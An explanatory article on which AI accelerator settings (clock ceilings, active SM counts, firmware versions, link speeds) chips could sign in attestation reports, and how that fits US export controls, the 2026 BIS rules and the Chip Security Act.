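# Which accelerator operating parameters are worth attesting for AI governance

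## Accelerator settings and what it means for a chip to sign them

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the matrix arithmetic of AI, such as a data-center graphics processor (GPU) or Google's TPU. Its identity and configuration include its model, firmware version, clock frequency and power limits, enabled features, and the speed of its links to other chips. Many recent accelerators can sign a report on some of these details with a key held inside the chip, and a remote party can check the signature. This procedure is called attestation. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2024), an industry specification, defines it as generating, conveying and appraising claims backed by cryptographic evidence. A claim is one statement in the report, such as the firmware version.

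Chip makers built attestation for security. It lets a customer who rents a GPU in someone else's data center check that the chip is genuine and runs unaltered firmware before sending it private data. For AI governance, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests that the signed reports that attestation produces could also help a regulator or the parties to a treaty verify how much computation a developer used to train a model, or how many accelerators it connected. Some rules already depend on such quantities. US export controls score chips partly by their peak performance, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

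Whether a signed setting helps with any of this depends on the setting. A chip can easily sign its firmware version, but that reveals little about speed. Clock frequency directly affects speed, but an operator may be able to change it a second after the chip signs it.

### The parts of an accelerator

NVIDIA's H100 is a convenient example because outsiders have studied its control hardware closely. It dates from 2022, and NVIDIA has since released faster chips.

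The H100 does its arithmetic in streaming multiprocessors (SMs), identical blocks that each contain four tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices. The full die has 144 SMs, according to NVIDIA (2022), but the chips on sale have fewer. The SXM5 version, which goes into servers with four or eight linked GPUs, has 132, and the PCIe version, a card for standard server slots, has 114. The package also holds five stacks of memory chips (DRAM) next to the die, with a total capacity of 80 GB. The SXM version exchanges data with this memory at 3.35 TB/s and the PCIe version at 2 TB/s, according to NVIDIA's datasheet. PCIe connects the accelerator to its host computer at 128 GB/s, counting both directions, and NVLink connects it to other accelerators at up to 900 GB/s. NVLink's bandwidth matters for governance because nobody trains a frontier model on one chip, and O'Gara and colleagues call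 high-bandwidth communication between accelerators a key requirement for such training.

The chip also contains small control processors, which do no AI arithmetic. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out what these processors do by instrumenting NVIDIA's open-source driver, intercepting its traffic with the chip and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. The Foundation Security Processor boots early and checks the firmware that the other processors will run. The GPU System Processor initializes the chip and manages its resources. A third processor, SEC2, appears to produce the signed report, although an NVIDIA talk credited the Foundation Security Processor with that job. The firmware is closed, so outsiders cannot settle this, but it matters little to a verifier because the scheme trusts both processors anyway.

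Firmware is the code that runs on these control processors. On the H100, some of it comes with the kernel driver, the software on the host computer that controls the accelerator. The driver loads the firmware images into ordinary host memory and passes their location to the chip. The chip copies them in and checks NVIDIA's digital signature before running them. The owner of the host can therefore choose a driver release, and with it a firmware version, but cannot substitute firmware that NVIDIA did not sign.

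### Peak performance

The most important number about an accelerator comes from a short formula:

**peak performance = arithmetic units × operations per unit per clock cycle × clock frequency**

A thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, shows the calculation. With 16-bit numbers, one H100 SM completes 4,096 floating-point operations per cycle, against 2,048 for an SM of the preceding A100. NVIDIA gives the PCIe version of the H100 a peak of 756 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s). Dividing that by 114 SMs × 4,096 gives a clock of 1,620 MHz, which matches the maximum that NVIDIA's whitepaper lists for tensor-core work on that card. The datasheet lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for the SXM version, but that figure counts sparsity, a feature that doubles the rate for matrices with a set pattern of zeros. Dividing half that figure by 132 SMs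 × 4,096 gives a clock of about 1,830 MHz.

Some of these factors are more fixed than others. The number of units is set when the chip is sold. Operations per cycle depend on the chip's design and on the number format, which the user's program chooses. The H100 does twice as many with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. The clock is a setting, and a signed "maximum clock" would have to state which kind of work it applies to. The PCIe board's specification lists a top frequency of 1,755 MHz, but using that in the formula instead of 1,620 MHz would give 819 TFLOP/s, which is 8% too high.

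Real programs run below the peak because the arithmetic units stall whenever memory or links deliver data too slowly. The formula is still a sound upper bound on what the chip could do.

### Four ways of fixing a setting

The factory fixes some parameters by blowing fuses, which are one-time programmable bits that software cannot restore. NVIDIA identifies each H100 by a unique key burned into its fuses. Fuses probably also set the number of active SMs, since they are the industry's usual way to disable the rest, but NVIDIA's description of the H100 gives the counts without explaining the method. A verifier would want to confirm it, because if firmware only hides the extra SMs, different firmware could bring them back.

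Signed firmware fixes other parameters at boot. These include the firmware version and tables of limits, where vendors normally keep the highest permitted clock and power. An owner who wants different limits needs different firmware signed by the vendor.

An administrator chooses a few modes that the chip applies at its next reset. One of these on the H100 is confidential-computing mode, in which the accelerator encrypts its traffic with the host and blocks most host access to its registers and memory. Gu and colleagues found that this setting can be stored in a small memory chip attached to the GPU and has no effect until the reset.

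The remaining settings can be changed while the chip runs. For example, the H100's power limit is configurable up to 700 W, according to its datasheet. Software changes these settings by sending commands to the control processors or by writing to registers, the small memory cells that govern the hardware. Administrators of the host can freely read and modify the H100's control registers when confidential-computing mode is off. With the mode on, Gu and colleagues read the whole 16 MB register window and got a non-zero value from only 1,042 of about 4.2 million positions. They tested only reads, and they could not tell what the 1,042 do without NVIDIA's documentation.

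Here is where the main parameters fall. Most have a ceiling that something fixes early and a working value that something else fixes later.

| Parameter | What fixes the identity or ceiling | What can change the working value |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Fuses, at manufacture | Nothing short of physical tampering |
| Firmware version | Signed firmware, at boot | A boot with another signed version |
| Debug state (whether test access to the chip's internals is open) | Usually fuses | On some designs, an unlock signed by the manufacturer |
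| Clock ceiling | Hardware design and signed firmware | An administrator's lower cap, while the chip runs |
| Power limit | Signed firmware | An administrator, while the chip runs |
| Partitioning mode | Hardware design (at most seven partitions on the H100) | An administrator, at reset or, on some generations, without one |
| Link speed | Hardware design and circuit board | Negotiation with the device at the other end |

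Partitioning mode divides one accelerator into several isolated smaller ones; NVIDIA's version is Multi-Instance GPU (MIG). Link speed is the setting least suited to signing by the chip, because it also depends on the server and the circuit board. An H100 in a server with the older PCIe generation gets 64 GB/s over PCIe instead of 128 GB/s. The PCIe card has an optional NVLink bridge to one other card at 600 GB/s, while NVLink connects the SXM version to every other GPU in its server at 900 GB/s.

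### The attestation exchange

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, sets out a common vocabulary for attestation in RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023). Five of the roles it defines matter here. The Attester is the device that produces the report, the Verifier checks the report, and the Relying Party acts on the Verifier's finding. The Endorser vouches that the device can be trusted to measure and sign, and the Reference Value Provider supplies the values that an approved device should show. One organization can hold several roles, and the manufacturer typically holds these last two. If a regulator checked H100s, the accelerator would be the Attester, NVIDIA would be the Endorser and Reference Value Provider, and the regulator would be the Relying Party. The regulator or a technical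 body working for it would be the Verifier.

The exchange runs as follows, with details from the H100 as Gu and colleagues describe them.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer burns the identity key into the chip and signs a certificate for it.
2. At each boot, the chip's trusted part records measurements. A measurement is a value, usually a hash, that stands for a piece of firmware or configuration; a hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the underlying data changes. The H100 mixes its fused secret with firmware measurements to derive the key that will sign reports, so altered firmware would lead to a different key.
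3. The Verifier sends an unpredictable random number, called a nonce.
4. The root of trust, the part of the chip that holds the identity key and whose honesty the scheme assumes, signs the nonce together with the measurements. An H100 report has room for 64 of them.
5. The Verifier checks that the nonce is the one it sent, that the signature is valid and that the signing key's certificates lead back to the manufacturer. On the H100 there are five certificates, and the host's driver supplies some of them. The Verifier therefore swaps in its own copy of the topmost one, so that a doctored driver cannot supply a false chain, and asks NVIDIA's server whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the others.
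6. The Verifier fetches the reference values for the stated driver and firmware versions, checks the manufacturer's signature on them as well, and compares them with the measurements one by one. A single mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

Policy determines what the Relying Party does next. In Google's data centers, according to the company's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024), a machine that fails attestation gets no jobs and goes to automatic repair. Most failures there come from bugs in software updates. A treaty verifier should expect the same and should not treat a mismatch as proof of cheating.

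The signed report covers only the attested state. It does not cover the kernel driver running on the host, because the driver is outside the chip. In confidential computing, a second report covers this software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that, for the generation after the H100, the remote party checks both the GPU's own report and a statement from the host's processor about the software in the protected virtual machine. No report covers the root of trust. For that, the Verifier has only the manufacturer's endorsement, which is awkward for a government that distrusts the manufacturer's home country.

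A hash alone does not let a Verifier check whether a setting falls within a range. Birkholz and colleagues allow for range checks, and most rules on chips would need them because they would set limits, such as a maximum number of operations or gigabytes per second. But a Verifier cannot recover a clock ceiling from the hash of the table that contains it. It can only check whether the table matches a known one. For a range check, either the chip must sign the number in the clear, or the manufacturer must publish which hash goes with which ceiling.

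### Three tests for a parameter

A parameter is worth attesting for governance if it passes three tests.

**Does it bound a quantity that a rule or a training estimate uses?** These quantities are mostly peak performance, memory bandwidth, the bandwidth of links between chips, and the total operations in a training run. The number of SMs bounds one of them, because together with a clock ceiling it caps peak performance by the formula above. A firmware version bounds nothing by itself, but it becomes useful if the manufacturer states that this version enforces a particular limit. A power limit bounds performance only loosely. In NVIDIA's preliminary figures for ten applications, the PCIe version of the H100 delivered 65% of the SXM version's performance on 50% of the power. The two versions also differ in SMs and memory, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of power, but it does show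 that watts do not convert into operations at one fixed rate.

**Does the chip's trusted part observe it directly?** Birkholz and colleagues require that the component being measured be unable to falsify what the measuring part reads. A control processor that reads a fuse or hashes its own firmware meets this requirement. One that signs a number received from the kernel driver does not, because the operator controls the driver and the signature proves only that the chip received the number. Most telemetry also fails, because data-center software collects the power, clock and utilization readings and the chip usually does not sign them. O'Gara and colleagues point out that signed accounts of computation would need meters on the chip itself, counting clock cycles or something similar. Some facts cannot be observed by any single chip. Network cards and switches receive information only about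 the devices directly connected to them, and a chip that can identify its neighbors still cannot count the devices in the cluster.

Some settings can change between one report and the next. The nonce proves that the chip signed the report after the Verifier sent it, but not that the chip read the setting then. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device may record values at boot and sign them much later. This delay is harmless for a fused parameter, and for firmware that hasn't been replaced since it was recorded. But if an operator can adjust a setting at will, the report gives only its value when it was recorded. For example, an operator could cap an H100 PCIe card at 810 MHz, let it sign a report, and then lift the cap. The signed clock would imply 378 TFLOP/s, but the card would be back at 756 TFLOP/s.

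Requesting reports more often, or at random times, helps less than it might seem, because the challenge usually reaches the chip through other hardware in the server. In Google's design, a management controller carries the challenge. The controller cannot forge the answer, but an operator who controlled it could delay the challenge briefly, lower the clock, and then pass the challenge on. A strict time limit on replies would make this harder. A more reliable fix is for the chip to sign data covering the whole interval since the last report, such as a cycle count or a record of when the setting changed, or to lock the setting until the next reset and sign the fact that it is locked.

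## What the export rules count

US export controls score a chip on the highest performance it could reach, regardless of its settings, so they largely avoid the problem of settings that change after the chip has signed them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the controls as numbered entries in a list of goods, and the main entry for AI chips is 3A090. Exporters need a license to send a chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds to China and certain other countries. Those thresholds, and the method for calculating them, determine which chip parameters matter legally.

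### The 2022 rule and chips "programmable to have" fast links

BIS created entry 3A090 in October 2022. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip fell into the entry only if it met both an arithmetic condition and a link condition. The arithmetic condition set a threshold of 4,800 for the chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second reaches it exactly. The link condition applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have an aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" of 600 GB/s or more over all inputs and outputs, excluding traffic with DRAM.

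The H100 exceeds both thresholds easily. The SXM version does 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity, which gives a score of 15,832, and its links total 1,028 GB/s (900 over NVLink and 128 over PCIe). The PCIe card reaches 728 GB/s only with the optional NVLink bridge. Shipping the card without the bridge would probably not have helped an exporter, because BIS assumed the transfer rate to be the highest the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure.

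A chip had to meet both conditions, so a manufacturer could take a fast chip out of the entry by slowing only its links, as NVIDIA did with the A800 and H800.

The words "programmable to have" matter for attestation because they make the method of limiting a chip legally relevant. Suppose a manufacturer limits a chip's links to 400 GB/s. Nobody can program the chip to exceed a limit set by fuses, but different firmware could lift a limit set by firmware, so a firmware-limited chip arguably still belongs in the entry. The entry's technical notes did not define "programmable", so it is unclear whether the chip would still be covered if only the manufacturer could sign the faster firmware. BIS may have chosen the phrase mainly for field-programmable logic devices, which the entry also covers and whose circuits the buyer configures. If the phrase also applies to firmware limits, though, an exporter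 or customs officer would need to know how the manufacturer enforces the limit. Data sheets rarely include that information, but a signed report on the chip's fuses and firmware could provide it.

### Total processing performance and performance density

A rewrite followed in October 2023. BIS had learned that some chips below the 2022 thresholds were nearly as useful for training AI models as the chips above them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore dropped the link condition from 3A090 and made arithmetic performance sufficient by itself. It also gave the score a name, total processing performance (TPP), and a formula:

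**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate computes A × B + C, the basic step in multiplying matrices. The TPP formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. For most accelerators, then, TPP is the advertised figure in TFLOP/s times the bit length, summed over all the processing units on the chip.

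BIS also narrowed its definition of bit length, from the length of the longest input or output in 2022 to the length of the longest input to the multiplication in 2023. Tensor cores often multiply 16-bit numbers and add the results in 32 bits, so an exporter using the 2022 definition could have calculated a score twice as high.

TPP multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the operation, so the choice of number format usually doesn't change the result. The H100, for example, does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so its TPP is the same in both formats. If a chip's score differs between formats, the highest score counts. Speedups from sparsity do not count towards TPP.

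The 2023 rule added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimeters. Only dies with non-planar transistors, the kind in modern high-performance chips, count towards the area. BIS reasoned that without a performance density measure, a buyer could purchase a larger number of smaller chips and combine them.

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
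|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip with a TPP of 4,000 on a 400 mm² die has a density of 10, which puts it in the stricter paragraph a. On an 800 mm² die, its density is 5 and it falls in paragraph b, where data-center chips could qualify for an exception that required the exporter to notify BIS in advance. The chip would need more than 2,500 mm² of silicon to fall outside both paragraphs. Fusing off some of the arithmetic units reduces TPP and density together, because the disabled circuits still occupy the die. NVIDIA's H20, which came after this rule, has reduced arithmetic performance.

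An accelerator cannot measure its own die area, but a verifier can use the chip's signed identity to determine its model and look up the area, which is the same for every chip of that model. No setting on the chip can change the result.

In the 2023 text, BIS excluded chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". A chip could not attest to the second condition, which depends on how its manufacturer designs and sells it.

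The rule is also slightly inconsistent about link speed. BIS told a commenter that it was keeping the transfer-rate parameter in 3A090, the main AI chip control, but the new paragraphs contain no such parameter, so link speed stopped counting toward that control in 2023. A threshold of 150 GB/s remains in 3A991, a much less restrictive entry that BIS justifies only on anti-terrorism grounds.

### The theoretical maximum and the current setting

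Under the 2023 technical notes, a chip's current setting is irrelevant. The rate of operations "is to be calculated at its maximum value theoretically possible", which is assumed to be the highest value the manufacturer claims for the chip. The 2022 notes had a similar instruction to calculate the rate with all processing elements operating at once.

An H100's TPP therefore stays at 15,832 even if an operator caps the chip at half its clock frequency or lowers its power limit. Dividing the chip into seven partitions does not change the figure either, because TPP covers every processing unit on the chip. So a signed report of the current value of any of these settings would not help an export official classify the chip.

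If the manufacturer itself limits a chip, by disabling some arithmetic units with fuses or capping the clock with signed firmware, it will advertise a lower figure, which the exporter can use. But the theoretical maximum and the advertised maximum may then differ. BIS assumes that they are equal and does not explain what happens if different firmware could make the chip faster than advertised.

For most chips, the choice of clock frequency used to calculate TPP doesn't change the license requirement. The PCIe version of the H100 has a TPP of about 12,100 at the tensor-core clock and about 13,100 at the board's higher top frequency, both far above the 4,800 threshold. The choice matters only if a chip's TPP is just below a threshold.

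### The January 2026 rule for China and Macau

Until 15 January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send 3A090 chips to China under a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips whose TPP is below 21,000 and whose total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. BIS gives NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Shipments from third countries still face a presumption of denial, as do shipments to Chinese companies' operations elsewhere.

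Memory bandwidth is now a legal criterion too. Total DRAM bandwidth covers all the memory chips that an accelerator exchanges data with, inside or outside its package. BIS separately defines interconnect bandwidth as the total two-way rate over all of the chip's inputs and outputs, excluding connections to other chips in the same package. Any path to DRAM has to appear in one total or the other, so a manufacturer cannot leave memory traffic out of both. However, the rule sets no ceiling on interconnect bandwidth, so memory that the chip reaches over an external link does not count toward the 6,500 GB/s ceiling on DRAM bandwidth.

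The application must contain five specifications:

- TPP
- total DRAM bandwidth
- interconnect bandwidth
- the capacity of the DRAM in the chip's package
- peak power consumption at maximum TPP

The applicant must also explain any change in the model's specifications since its launch or since earlier shipments. A manufacturer that lowered a clock ceiling to bring an existing model under 21,000 would therefore have to explain the change.

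The rule also caps the total TPP of a product that goes to China and Macau at 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States for use there. Every chip of a given model has the same TPP, so in practice this limits the number of chips. The remaining conditions concern supply, end uses, customer checks, remote users and physical security at the receiving site, and none depends on how the chips are configured.

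An independent laboratory must review every shipment before export. The lab must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there, and have no financial stake in any party to the transaction. It may choose a representative sample from each batch. BIS requires the lab to be able to confirm that TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and DRAM capacity "are at or below the specifications described in the license application."

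Peak power is not one of those four. The lab must also certify in general terms that the chip's "technical capabilities and functions" match the application, and BIS could read that as including power, but it did not explain why it left power off the list. The omission has little effect on classification, because there is no power limit. But the figure most useful for estimating how many chips a building's electricity supply could run may be an unverified claim by the applicant.

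The rule currently affects less trade than BIS intended. In late 2026, NVIDIA announced that it had stopped selling licensed H200 chips (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

### Two chips below the same limit

BIS's two examples fall at very different distances from the limit. The calculations below use the TPP formula from the 2023 rule, where it appeared in Technical Note 1. The January rule refers to it as Technical Note 2, so BIS has evidently renumbered the notes.

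NVIDIA rates the H200 at about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity, the same as the SXM version of the H100. Its TPP is therefore

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

AMD's MI325X has 304 compute units, AMD's counterpart to NVIDIA's SMs. Each completes 2,048 16-bit operations per clock cycle, and the maximum clock is 2.1 GHz. That gives about 1,307.4 trillion operations per second:

304 × 2,048 × 2.1 GHz × 16 ≈ 20,919

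| | H200 | MI325X |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 20,919 |
| Share of the 21,000 limit | 75% | 99.6% |
| Clock increase that would reach the limit | 33% | 0.4%, or about 8 MHz |

BIS presumably chose 21,000 so that the MI325X would fit under it. At 2,110 MHz the MI325X would score about 21,019, and an application to send it to China would again face a presumption of denial. Adding two compute units at the original clock would have the same effect. For this chip, a signed clock ceiling and a signed count of active units would both be useful to an export official. The signed ceiling would have to be precise enough to distinguish 2,100 MHz from 2,110 MHz.

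The same information about the H200 would be almost useless for applying this rule, because the chip's clock would have to rise by a third to reach the TPP threshold. The H200 uses the same die as the H100, and even if someone could reactivate its 12 disabled SMs, its TPP would rise only to about 17,270.

A clock ceiling matters to classification mainly when a chip is near a threshold. A chip's distance from a threshold doesn't indicate how much a higher clock would help with training. The extra 8 MHz would let the MI325X do 0.4% more arithmetic, which no developer would notice. A 20% increase in the H200's clock would matter a good deal to a developer but wouldn't change the license policy for the H200.

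### What a per-chip signature could add to the lab test

Running programs on a chip gives a lower bound on its peak performance, because another program or setting might be faster. BIS needs an upper bound, since the lab has to confirm that the chip is "at or below" its stated specifications. For the MI325X, the difference between passing and failing is 0.4%. Real programs usually fall short of the peak by far more than that, so no benchmark score could show that the chip passes.

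A lab would do better to calculate the peak from the number of active units, the operations per cycle and the clock ceiling. It can determine operations per cycle by experiment, and that figure is the same for every chip of a given design. It has to rely largely on the manufacturer for the other two. A signed report from the chip, giving its number of active units and its clock ceiling as plain numbers, would provide both for the specific chip being tested.

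Signatures would also extend the check from the sample to the whole shipment. BIS does not prescribe a sample size. If 1% of the chips in a large batch exceeded their specifications, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 would miss all of them 5% of the time. Collecting a signed report from every chip takes much less work than benchmarking them all, and it would find any that differed in a field the report covers.

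The lab's certificate covers a batch of chips, and the batch can change between the lab and the airport. If the exporter recorded every chip's identity key when the lab did its tests, BIS could later check whether a chip in a Chinese data center came from that shipment. A chip's identity is not an operating parameter, but it would probably be more useful for enforcing the January rule than anything else a chip could sign. It would also help with the 50% limit, which depends on counting chips.

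The lab finishes testing before export, and a firmware update could raise a clock ceiling afterwards. BIS does not require a second test, but it reserves the right to confirm applicants' certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate". One such method could be to request new signed reports, if the Chinese customer cooperated. The reports would need to show the firmware version and the ceiling it enforces. A higher ceiling would seldom affect compliance for an H200, but it could for an MI325X.

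Lab tests are still needed because the numbers in a signed report come from the manufacturer's own firmware, and the manufacturer wants the license. If the firmware reported the wrong ceiling, every chip would sign the same false number. Collecting more signatures would not expose the error, but a physical test could. If a lab measured an MI325X running at 2,150 MHz after the chip had signed a ceiling of 2,100 MHz, it would know something was wrong with the report. The two methods work fairly well together, because a few careful measurements show whether the signed fields can be believed, and the signatures then show whether the rest of the shipment matches.

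The five specifications also differ in how easily a chip could sign them. DRAM capacity is easy because the memory is inside the package and nobody can add more. For DRAM bandwidth, the chip would have to sign the memory's maximum clock speed as well as its width. For interconnect bandwidth, it would have to sign the highest rate its links support, not the rate they have negotiated. Peak power at maximum TPP is the hardest because it varies with the program. A chip could sign its highest permitted power limit instead, but that limit could be well above what the chip draws at maximum TPP.

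### The November 2026 rule on data centers and remote users

On 16 November 2026, BIS released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect three days later. Before then, Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in data centers outside China even though they could not import them, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

The new rule includes a worldwide control on data centers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that covered chips are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group lists 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Data centers that share computing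 resources or workloads count together. Access through an intermediary counts too, and so does access that begins after the chips have arrived, so an operator may need authorization for chips it installed long ago. Exporters are expected to keep records of how the data center checks its customers' ownership.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that 12,000,000 TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The TPP figures above give 758 H200s or 574 MI325Xs. At 16 bits, that much hardware peaks at 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second and would need more than four years at full speed to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked 2023 executive order. A customer could rent from several data centers and stay below the limit at each. But if it trained one model across all of them, the data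 centers would share a workload and would presumably count as linked.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a new license requirement, with an exception for transactions among preapproved entities. Other provisions restrict chip designers, foundries and packaging companies.

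These measures concern where chips are, how many there are and who uses them, and have almost nothing to do with settings. The data-center threshold uses a performance score, TPP, but 3A090 defines TPP as a theoretical maximum. On the same definition, an operator with 1,500 H200s would still have 23.7 million TPP after halving every chip's clock speed. An official would need the model and identity of each chip to verify the total, and the operator's customer records to verify the rest, because an accelerator cannot detect who ultimately owns the company renting it.

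Partitioning may be an exception. An operator can rent out one-seventh of an H100, which gives the customer access to only part of the chip's TPP. If BIS counted access by partition, the partitioning mode would affect how close an operator was to the limit, and a signed record of the mode over the whole rental period would have some value.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, first introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips sent abroad to have some mechanism for detecting smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* lists its main provisions as location verification, a duty on manufacturers to report credible information about diversion, and a Commerce Department study of further safeguards.

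The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval needed to attach it to the defense authorization act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips comparable to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, one generation newer than the H200.

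*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that the House committee passed, which would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", such as China. The mechanism could use software, firmware or hardware, or be physical, such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the options as facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip. A company attestation here is a firm's statement, with no signature from the chip, so Commerce could satisfy the act without device attestation.

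Rehman, who notes that she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, and that an operator with enough notice could move chips before the inspectors came. She is right, and signed settings have the same weakness.

The industry's main objection has been that tracking may not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, has since claimed that NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. There is no written record of those conversations, and NVIDIA did not comment on his claim. The company's announcement in late 2026 is better evidence. It said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, its chip-monitoring software,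 which can track chips' locations.

The act would regulate chips' location, not their clocks, power limits, partitions or link speeds, and it would require a chip's signature only to prove which chip had answered a location request. The Commerce Department's study of further safeguards might eventually lead to rules about settings. Firmware version is the one operating parameter that could matter sooner. If Commerce chose a location check that runs in firmware, an operator could try to avoid it by loading an older signed version that lacked the check, so a verifier would want the chip to sign a report of the version it was running.

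## What current accelerators sign

NVIDIA's data-center GPUs sign their firmware version, a unique identity and a set of hashes. They do not sign a clock ceiling or a count of active SMs, at least not in a form that anyone outside NVIDIA can read. An export official therefore could not calculate a chip's TPP from its signed report alone.

### NVIDIA's list of claims

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that the company's attestation software produces for a GPU. The GPU signs a report consisting mostly of hashes, and the software checks that report and writes its findings as named claims. A customer can run the software itself or send the report to NVIDIA's online Remote Attestation Service. A regulator using the online service would have to trust NVIDIA to read the report correctly. Running the software would let the regulator check the GPU's signature independently, but the regulator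 would still need NVIDIA's reference values.

Version 3.0 of the list, the newest in April 2026, has 31 detailed claims about a GPU and six that summarize the result. Twenty-one of the detailed claims record steps in the check, such as whether the nonce matched, whether the software could obtain the reference files and whether any certificate had expired. The other ten describe the GPU. The table lists eight of them, leaving out the firmware maker's ID and a check on the chip's generation, which matter little here. VBIOS is the firmware stored in flash memory on the GPU's board.

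| Claim | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware model | The kind of GPU | Whether products that share a die have different names |
| Unique identity | Which individual chip signed | Where the chip is and who is using it |
| Secure boot | That the chip checks firmware signatures when it starts | What the firmware permits |
| Debug status | Whether debug facilities are on | Whether anyone used them earlier |
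| VBIOS version | Which firmware is on the board | The clock and power limits in that firmware |
| Driver version | Which driver release supplied the rest of the firmware | Whether the driver on the host is genuine |
| Measurement match | That the hashes have approved values | What each hash covers |
| Switch connections (optional) | Which NVLink switches the GPU connects to | Link speeds, and GPUs in other servers |

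The hardware model would probably be most useful to an export official, who could use it to look up the chip's TPP. But NVIDIA describes this claim only as a text string, which may name the die and not the product. The H100, H200, H800 and slower H20 all use the GH100 die, so an official who saw only "GH100" could not tell which TPP applied. The unique identity would identify the product if NVIDIA recorded which product each chip was sold as and shared that record with the official. The VBIOS version might also identify it, since NVIDIA presumably writes different firmware for products with different limits.

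A verifier could also infer a clock or power ceiling from the VBIOS version if NVIDIA published the ceilings that each version enforces. NVIDIA would have to cover many versions. Its own example is 96.00.9F.00.01. Gu and colleagues tested an H100 with 96.00.61.00.01, and they note that running several H100s together in confidential-computing mode requires 96.00.BC.00.01 or later.

A verifier needs to know a chip's secure boot and debug status before it can rely on anything else in the report, although neither limits performance. Someone with debug access might be able to change the chip's settings or firmware after the chip has measured them. NVIDIA does not explain whether the GPU signs secure boot and debug status as separate fields or the software infers them from matching hashes.

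The list of switch connections comes closest to describing a cluster. In the eight-GPU server that Gu and colleagues used, every H100 connects to all four NVSwitches, the chips that route NVLink traffic. If eight GPUs each listed the same four switches, a verifier could conclude they were in the same server. The list does not cover the network cards that join servers into a training cluster. NVIDIA probably added this claim for privacy, because the H100 does not encrypt NVLink traffic even in confidential-computing mode and a customer would want to know which switches the data passes through.

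The certificate claims could help with enforcement. NVIDIA can revoke a chip's certificate, and the software then reports the revocation and the reason. If NVIDIA learned that someone had smuggled a particular GPU, it could make that GPU fail every later attestation. The GPU could still train models, so revocation would matter only to customers or officials who asked for a report.

Version 3.0 has no claim for the clock, power limit, partitioning mode, link speed, number of active SMs, memory capacity or confidential-computing mode. The two earlier versions of the list don't either. Version 1.0's online service did return the number of each record that failed to match, along with the expected and actual values, but version 3.0 has no claim for this.

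NVIDIA's description of the list is out of date for newer chips. According to the entry for the generation check, a GPU must be Ampere (the A100's generation) or Hopper (the H100's), but NVIDIA also uses the same software and online service to attest its two later generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Those chips probably produce the same claims, although the underlying reports may contain different records.

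### The 64 records in an H100 report

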